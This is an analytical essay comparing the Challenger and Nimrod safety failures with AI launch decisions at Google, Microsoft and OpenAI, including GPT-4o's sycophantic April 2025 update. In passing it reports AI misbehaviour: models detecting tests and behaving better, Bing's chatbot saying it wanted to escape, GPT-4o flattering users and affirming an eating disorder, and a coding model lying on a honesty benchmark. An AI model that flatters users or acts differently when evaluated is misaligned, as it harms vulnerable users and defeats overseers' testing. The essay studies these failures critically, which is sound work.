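The commission put much of the blame on poor communication, and thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Aldrich and the other senior officials said they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. But poor communication cannot be the whole explanation. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, put more weight on years of bad technical judgment.

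A harsher explanation, which sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, is that managers understood the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. Some evidence supports this. Two NASA officials told the commission that headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, although the man who signed it denied this. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that Thiokol might lose its NASA contract over the O-rings, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer".

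Diane Vaughan initially had a similar suspicion but came to reject it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the managers and engineers sincerely believed the boosters were safe enough and had mostly followed NASA's rules in reaching that belief. At each step they examined the damage, found an explanation, calculated a margin and recorded the result. Damage that would have alarmed them in 1977 was routine by 1985. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule or lying.

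Vaughan also explained why the warnings seemed less clear at the time than they do now. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without. Others seemed weak. The January 1985 flight followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so few people expected such cold again. Later that year damage occurred on nearly every flight, and people stopped treating it as a signal.

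Vaughan's account fits the years of reviews well. Thiokol's own engineers wrote many of the arguments for continuing to fly, and Boisjoly had accepted them under normal conditions. A manager who expected a disaster would also have had little reason to launch that morning, since Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Her account fits the teleconference less well, because the engineers saw the danger and said so. Vaughan answers that NASA's culture required numbers, and the engineers had mostly a strong impression. That may explain why the managers were unconvinced, but pressure from an important customer probably mattered too.

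The two explanations call for different remedies. Heavier penalties might deter a manager who knowingly gambles, but they would do little to change the decisions of one who sincerely thinks the risk is small. That manager needs someone outside the group to take a fresh look at the evidence.

Earlier safe flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Feynman compared the decisions to launch to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the next one look safer. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), an online essay, NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. After those flights, someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should have been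 only 56% confident in management's.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case for an aircraft lists the hazards that could destroy it, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and explains what keeps the risk acceptably low. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began after the aircraft had been flying for about thirty years. It lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

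BAE Systems, a defense manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards for the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the contract, signed off BAE's work and dealt with the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, another defense company, acted as independent adviser and was meant to provide an outside check.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ had all failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It still gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. The project team did not read the reports carefully before signing, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read them.

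One of the hazards was a fire caused by fuel reaching a hot pipe, and such a fire destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems had not assessed this hazard properly, and the project team had then rated it "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will tend to see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The flying record was also less relevant than it looked. The RAF had fitted permanent in-flight refueling equipment only in about 1989, and Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* gives an overflow during refueling as the likely source of the fuel.

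The project team was also short of time and attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes how the ministry's logistics organization had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A review team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team's leader, George Baber, said he had at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not excuse them.

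Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that Haddon-Cave counted normalization of deviance among the causes that the Nimrod shared with Columbia, the shuttle that broke up in 2003. Probative blindness seems a better description of the Nimrod safety case. NASA's reviewers measured the damage and talked themselves into accepting it, whereas the Nimrod's reviewers took confidence from an analysis that several of them had barely read.

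The RAF would almost certainly have kept flying the Nimrod without a safety case, as it had for decades. The safety case did harm mainly by missing the fire risk. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have exposed that risk and prevented the accident.

### The comparison with AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They draw on Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identify four mechanisms:

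- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and people who want to wait have to prove that a launch is dangerous.
- **False assurance from past success.** Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes the next release easier to approve.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety staff, product staff and executives work separately, so warnings may not reach the people who decide.
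- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers write, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

The fourth mechanism is the easiest to confirm, because the developers' own safety frameworks set out who runs the tests and who decides. Barkett and colleagues base their case for structural secrecy partly on researchers who resigned and publicly accused their companies of putting products first. These accounts are useful, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample. Warnings that companies missed in 2026 are more direct evidence.

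Their claim about the burden of proof is weaker. They call the shift at AI companies "structurally identical" to the one at NASA, but cite mostly general work on AI races, including a 2014 book that predates OpenAI. None of that work is based on observing a launch decision. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule out that the model was, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch. That doesn't show whether executives keep it there under pressure.

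Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. They chose cases that investigators had documented thoroughly, which meant choosing only ones that ended in disaster.

### What AI evaluations have instead of burned O-rings

NASA's engineers had more direct evidence than AI evaluators do. They tested the same kind of seal that flew, measured its erosion in thousandths of an inch, and knew roughly what conditions it would face on each ascent. AI evaluators have scores on tasks that stand in for real harm, the opinions of experts who have tried to misuse a model, and transcripts of odd behavior. They have no agreed equivalent of the 0.095 inches of erosion at which an O-ring still sealed.

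A developer also doesn't know in advance how a model will be used. It releases the model to millions of people, who connect it to tools and find uses that nobody tested, and some of them look for ways around the safeguards. Unlike an O-ring, some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

Past success is an even worse guide for AI companies than it was for NASA. The shuttle flew with much the same booster joint each time, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. A year without incidents on the old model is only weak evidence that the new one is safe.

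In other respects AI developers are better placed. They can repeat a test thousands of times, while NASA had only 24 earlier flights. They can also release a model to a small group first, watch how people use it, and withdraw it if necessary, although they can't withdraw a model they have published for anyone to download. This approach can provide excellent evidence of common problems, such as a model flattering its users, soon after release. It helps much less with a rare catastrophe, which might not show up in the records until it was too late.

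Better data would not be enough on its own, since NASA had good data and misread it. An outside reviewer, which Barkett and colleagues recommend, would not be enough either. QinetiQ was independent of both the author and the customer of the Nimrod's safety case, but approved it anyway. An outside reviewer also has to read the evidence, have time to question it, and be willing to refuse approval.

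The Apollo essay describes a more hopeful precedent. After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for about twenty months, redesigned the spacecraft and still reached the moon in 1969. But NASA stopped because people had died, and it is harder to stop because of a warning, as Thiokol's engineers wanted.

Barkett and colleagues propose looking for drift before a disaster by studying how developers revise their safety frameworks. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, the rules should loosen after competitors' launches. This would be worth doing, but the results may be hard to interpret. A rival's new model is often both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do, and a company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was too strict. To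 distinguish learning from normalized deviance, researchers would need to know what evidence the company had when it changed the rule, and whether it would have accepted the same evidence as a reason to tighten it.

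## Bard, Bing and Gemini: launch reviews overruled, bypassed or carried over

Most of what the public knows about early AI launches comes from journalists rather than official inquiries. Reporters have seen some internal documents and recordings, but many of their sources are employees who spoke only anonymously. Their reporting is good enough to trace three releases in which a safety review had less influence than it was supposed to. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before a safety board had reviewed it. In 2023, a manager at Google reportedly rewrote her own reviewers' assessment of the chatbot Bard. In 2026, Google released a much stronger version of Gemini and at first cited safety tests of the older one.

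### Bard: the missing recommendation

For years Google was reluctant to release a chatbot. In 2020 it held back one called Meena as too risky, according to three people cited in an April 2023 New York Times story, which Communications Today also ran as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" within weeks. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, whose Responsible Innovation group reviewed products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting. In a recording the Times reviewed, she later told her staff that Walker had said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

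Google scored its products on how ready they were for release, and Gennai also prepared her staff to accept lower scores. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that she told a meeting in December that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, though child safety still had to reach 100%. She said this before her team reviewed Bard, but she reportedly gave a lack of time as the reason and cited no new evidence that biased answers were less harmful than Google had thought.

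Before the launch, Google asked about 80,000 employees to try Bard, according to Futurism. In screenshots that Bloomberg obtained, one tester called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a note saying, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard often got simple facts wrong. The leaked comments are too few to show what most testers found.

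The formal review came in March. Two people familiar with it told the Times that two members of Gennai's team judged Bard unready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the launch. The sources said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's anonymous sources also said she overruled the assessment. Neither news organization quoted either version of the document.

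Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks to the analysis. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch.

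The two sides disagree about whether Gennai softened the risks, and only the drafts could settle that. They hardly disagree about whether she removed the reviewers' recommendation. She did not deny it in the replies that the two outlets printed, and she had a reason to remove it if reviewers were not supposed to make one. The senior leaders probably received a longer list of risks without the conclusion that two reviewers had drawn from it. NASA's top officials similarly received a one-page chart on O-ring damage that left out temperature.

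According to employees who spoke to Bloomberg, Google's leaders decided in December that the public might forgive a new product's flaws if Google called it an experiment. Inside the company, by Gennai's own explanation, that label also meant that reviewers had no say in whether the product should launch.

A lighter review can be reasonable for a small trial, which may reveal everyday problems that staff would miss. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates, and Gennai said that extra guardrails, disclaimers and continued training made it safer. If the debates did lead to the limited release, the objections narrowed the launch. But Google's leaders had apparently settled on the "experiment" label about three months before the reviewers submitted their assessment, so the idea can't have come from that assessment. A trial also protects people only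 if bad results could stop the wider release. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21, and by early April it was already promising to build generative AI into its search engine.

Launching Bard may still have been defensible. Some employees thought that Google had checked it sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. The main complaint about Bard was that it made things up, but its rivals did too. The process was harder to defend, because nobody outside the group of senior leaders could tell who, if anyone, had weighed the reviewers' objection.

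Neither story named anyone involved in the review except Gennai, who said others made the decision. Two employees told Bloomberg that Google's ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Both stories appeared within a month of the launch, and neither reported any consequence for the leaders who approved it.

### Bing: approval after the fact

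Microsoft had a stronger form of review, at least on paper. In a 2023 response to a British government request, it described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, whose models it was building into its products. The companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. They had applied the process to several models, including GPT-4.

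Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, publicly challenged this account in June 2024. He told the New York Times (Roose, 2024) that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider release.

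Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, but he did so under his own name. He had also refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, putting shares worth about $1.7 million at risk. He therefore probably didn't invent the story, though he could have been wrong about the details.

Microsoft at first said that he was wrong. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved technology based on GPT-4 before Microsoft first released it in early 2023. The NZ Herald included the denial in its story, and it weakened the allegation for a while. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied the only specific one.

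After the Times published the story, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw said the company had found "after more research" that Bing ran "a small flight", a limited test on real users, with results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

So Microsoft has confirmed the central claim, that the test went ahead without prior review. Shaw's statement does not address Kokotajlo's other claim, that the board heard about strange behavior and let the rollout continue. The only source for that claim is Kokotajlo's secondhand account.

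Other reporting makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Bing's chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, became notorious soon after its February 2023 launch, when it told Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Users in India had apparently seen some of this behavior months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). But Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with "earlier models", so some of the complaints may have been about a different system. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to move slowly because Bing's inaccurate and strange answers might take time to fix, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

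Shaw's first answer may well have been an honest mistake. If so, Microsoft still had no reliable record at hand, more than a year later, of which models it had shown to the public. A safety board needs such a record because it can't check whether a model was approved without knowing that the model is running.

The India test also shows the weakness of a board that reviews only the models others bring to it. The team that wants to run a test, which has the most to lose from a delay, has to decide whether the test needs approval. Someone at Microsoft may have thought that a small trial of an early version did not count as a release. Approval afterwards could still have affected the wider launch, but it could not protect the people who had already used the model. Other teams may also have learned from it that they could skip the board and ask later. Microsoft and OpenAI could have prevented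 this with a technical lock that stopped public products from running a new model until the board had recorded its approval.

The only executive known to have faced consequences over the India test worked at OpenAI, not at Microsoft. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, learned of "the breach" when an employee took her aside after a meeting. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to an account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told Farrow and Marantz that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

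The incident was one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had accused him of a general lack of candor, so his return did not reflect a judgment on the India test.

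Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, but the verdict did not settle who should have stopped the test in India. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the judge said that it was "not a trial on the safety of AI", according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. Helen Toner, another of the former directors, said in a deposition that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported.

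### Gemini 3 Deep Think: old tests for a new model

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use much more computing power on a problem before answering. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's announcement listed several benchmark results but no safety results, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin publicly asked whether he had missed the system card.

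Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run "additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, likewise describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation.

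The name mattered because Google has different rules for testing new models and new versions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company carries out a risk assessment for the first public release of a new frontier model. It assesses a later version only if it judges that the version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and it can skip steps where it considers the earlier assessment still appropriate. If Google regards a release as the old model thinking for longer, it can therefore argue that there is nothing new to assess.

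Even so, Google's first answer was weak. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% looks like a material increase in performance, whatever the company calls the model. The lower score belongs to Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think, so part of the difference came from the mode rather than the update. Abstract puzzles are also a poor measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But the framework's condition covers any material increase in performance. That breadth makes sense because a model that has become much better at reasoning in general may also have become better at dangerous tasks, and Google can find out only by testing.

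A large jump also undermines Google's reason for reusing old tests. The company sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level as a "safety buffer". If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is 100 points on some scale and Google expects models to gain at most 20 points between rounds. It would set the alert at 80. If a model scored 75, Google would assume that its immediate successors would score no more than 95. But a successor that gained 30 points would reach 105 before anyone had tested it.

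Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity, so the company could not assume that a stronger version would stay below the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Google therefore did extra testing in this area, and that the new model was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level.

The rest of the card is mostly reassuring. Google reported a "full evaluation" that concentrated on Deep Think mode and found the model below the alert threshold in every other area. On a set of AI research tasks, the model's average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is roughly the human reference level. The model also achieved near-perfect results on three tests of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. Because these safety-relevant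 abilities had changed, the old evaluations would not have adequately replaced new ones.

The card dates its results only to February 2026, so Google could have obtained them before or after it released Deep Think. If Google had finished testing by February 12, the public was not using an untested model, and the company's fault was a misleading answer and a week's delay in publishing. If it had not, people who paid for Deep Think spent up to seven days using a model whose dangers Google was still measuring. It seems more likely that Google had finished, because a full evaluation takes time and the card came out soon after the release, but outsiders could not have known this when the model launched.

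Google had handled earlier versions of Deep Think more carefully. In August 2025 it gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a separate safety review because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, according to The Decoder. The review found that the model might have reached an early warning level for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, and Google added safeguards. In November 2025 the company announced Gemini 3 Deep Think but delayed its release for more safety testing, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported.

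The closer precedent is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released an "experimental" version on March 25, 2025, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, but published no model card with it. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published a card. It eventually did, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on May 9, deferred the detailed technical report until the 2.5 models became generally available. As with Bard, labeling the product as unfinished allowed Google to release the model before the full safety evidence.

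Other developers have also avoided a rule by arguing that it didn't apply. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Gallagher writes that one week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

No one at Google publicly took responsibility for releasing Deep Think without a new card, and a spokesperson gave the company's answers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Gallagher points out that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Google's size. Google revised its framework two months later. An online analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the new text clearer about when and how the company reassesses new versions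 of a model.

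## GPT-4o: a fixed launch date and a sycophantic update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for the next fifteen months it was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. Before the launch, safety staff rushed their tests to meet a date that executives had already set. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update because users in a trial had liked it, even though some of its experts had doubts. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI ran its checks before both releases, but Microsoft did not do so before its early test of GPT-4 in India.

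### One week of testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three anonymous sources said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the launch before the testing began.

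OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date before they had any evaluation results. That matters more than the party, which proves little because a company can book one early and cancel it. The employees mostly expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company was treating its new procedure as an afterthought.

Lindsey Held, OpenAI's spokesperson, responded that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. She said it would allow more time in future. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results.

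So the two sides agree about most of the facts. They disagree about whether hurried tests were good enough.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on August 8, almost three months after the launch. The advisory group had rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. Under the framework's first version, only a high rating would have held up the release.

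GPT-4o was far from that in most areas. With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. Its political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but did better in three of twelve comparisons.

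Two outside organizations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the model after OpenAI had released its text version. METR gave it 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results. OpenAI therefore probably reached the right answer about severe harm in its hurried week of testing. In a statement for the AI Seoul Summit later that May, OpenAI listed internal and external testing before release first among its safety practices. Outside red-teamers did test GPT-4o before release, starting in March, but METR and Apollo did not.

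OpenAI held back the model's voice mode for longer, and testing clearly changed that product. Red-teaming continued until late June. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI added a filter that cuts off any unapproved voice. It also trained the model not to identify people from their voices, which raised correct refusals from 83% to 98%. Voice was newer and probably had more faults to find, but the staff also had time to fix them.

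### What a test can do once the date is fixed

In April 2024, the testing team's representative agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which model the public got, even though the launch date was fixed.

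This is a real safeguard, but its value depends on the quality of the test. In the made-up example used earlier, one new model in ten is dangerous, a launch brings in 20 and a dangerous one loses 100. Suppose the company also has an older version that is certainly safe but brings in only 15. If it launches the new model after a pass and the old one after a fail, it can expect 11.7 per launch with the weak test and 18.3 with the strong one. With only the weak test, it would do better to launch the old version every time and get 15.

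OpenAI's staff presumably thought the risk from GPT-4o was much lower than one in ten. If it was 1%, the company could expect about 19 per launch with or without the weak test. When everyone is justifiably confident that a model will pass, a hurried test adds almost nothing to the decision. It can still create a record of compliance and give staff practice for a later model that might be dangerous.

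A fixed launch date does the most damage when evaluation results are ambiguous. A reviewer who finds an odd score would normally ask for another experiment. When the launch is days away, the reviewer has to decide instead whether the score is alarming enough to replace the model with an older version. Replacing it also doesn't help if the older version has the same fault.

### From months to days

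Held's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough. Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models. Some testers were getting less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

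The sources had complaints besides the schedule. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models given extra training on dangerous subjects such as virology, to show what a determined attacker might achieve. According to the Financial Times, it had done so only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model. Former safety researcher Steven Adler said the company could be underestimating the worst risks as a result. OpenAI also ran some safety tests on "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that it improved further before release.

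OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, that there was no agreed recipe for the extra training, and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework.

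Automation works well for tests with a fixed list of questions, because a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It works less well for red-teaming, because people need time to get to know a model. A tester with less than a week would have missed the capabilities that took two months to find in GPT-4, though those may be an extreme case.

### The evidence before the April 2025 update

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes how this happened.

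To update a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the model's memory and its use of fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

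OpenAI then had four main kinds of evidence about the finished update:

| Check | Result | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good | Hardly, since none measured it |
| Safety evaluations | Good | Hardly, since they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Yes |
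| A/B tests, which gave the update to a small share of users | Users liked it | No, because flattery would also please them |

The expert testers talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The company said that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a somewhat different account. A member of the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, told the newspaper that the team had found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy.

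Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test finding. In that case, OpenAI's process failed to record a warning that its own specialists had raised.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its published guide to model behavior, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not yet reached the people who approved launches. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

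### Why the numbers won

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to trust its good results or the expert testers' "subjective flags". It said that it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

One reason is that the company had come to rely on usage figures. In early 2023, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, arranged to track how often people used it, which was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had also hired thousands of people in a few years, and Porter argued that numbers carry the most weight among relative strangers.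 A tester who says a model feels off has much the same problem as Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his worry about the O-rings.

The usage figures were weaker evidence for the update than they appeared, because as long as users enjoy flattery, good A/B results don't count against the expert testers' concern. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one update in ten is too sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates do well in an A/B test, compared with 60% of good ones. A good result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 14%. Suppose also that the testers object to 70% of sycophantic updates and 20% of good ones. If they object to an update with a good A/B result, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to 37%.

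The A/B test also shared a flaw with the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers users liked, then evaluated it partly by whether users liked its answers. Because OpenAI was choosing among several versions, picking the one users liked best would tend to favor the most flattering one.

### How the harm came to light

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, and users began complaining at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

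By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was quick, but the restored version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to restore an older version because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

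OpenAI had received an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Some might have had a crisis anyway. But HH was available for only a few days and can't account for most of the cases, which suggests that the versions OpenAI kept could also be dangerous for vulnerable users.

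### An honest gap or a biased process?

A more charitable reading is that OpenAI lacked a way to measure the problem. It had run all its usual tests, but nobody knew how to quantify the testers' unease. The company fixed the problem within days and was unusually open about it afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025).

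A less charitable reading is that, under OpenAI's process, only evidence in favor of launching counted. OpenAI says vibe checks are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so overruling them because the evaluations and A/B tests looked good defeats their purpose. OpenAI also said it had mostly used its evaluations of problems such as hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block launches.

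The second reading explains more, and it does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith. Since 2023, OpenAI had tracked how often people returned, but its choices about what to measure still left it without a launch test for sycophancy in 2025. A product manager could use good usage figures to make a strong case for launching, but a tester with a correct hunch had no agreed way to stop the launch. OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company but did not name the person who made the decision.

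### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to make several other changes:

- It would treat behavior problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would give more weight to spot checks by expert testers.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update in an "alpha" phase before launch.
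- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better check whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

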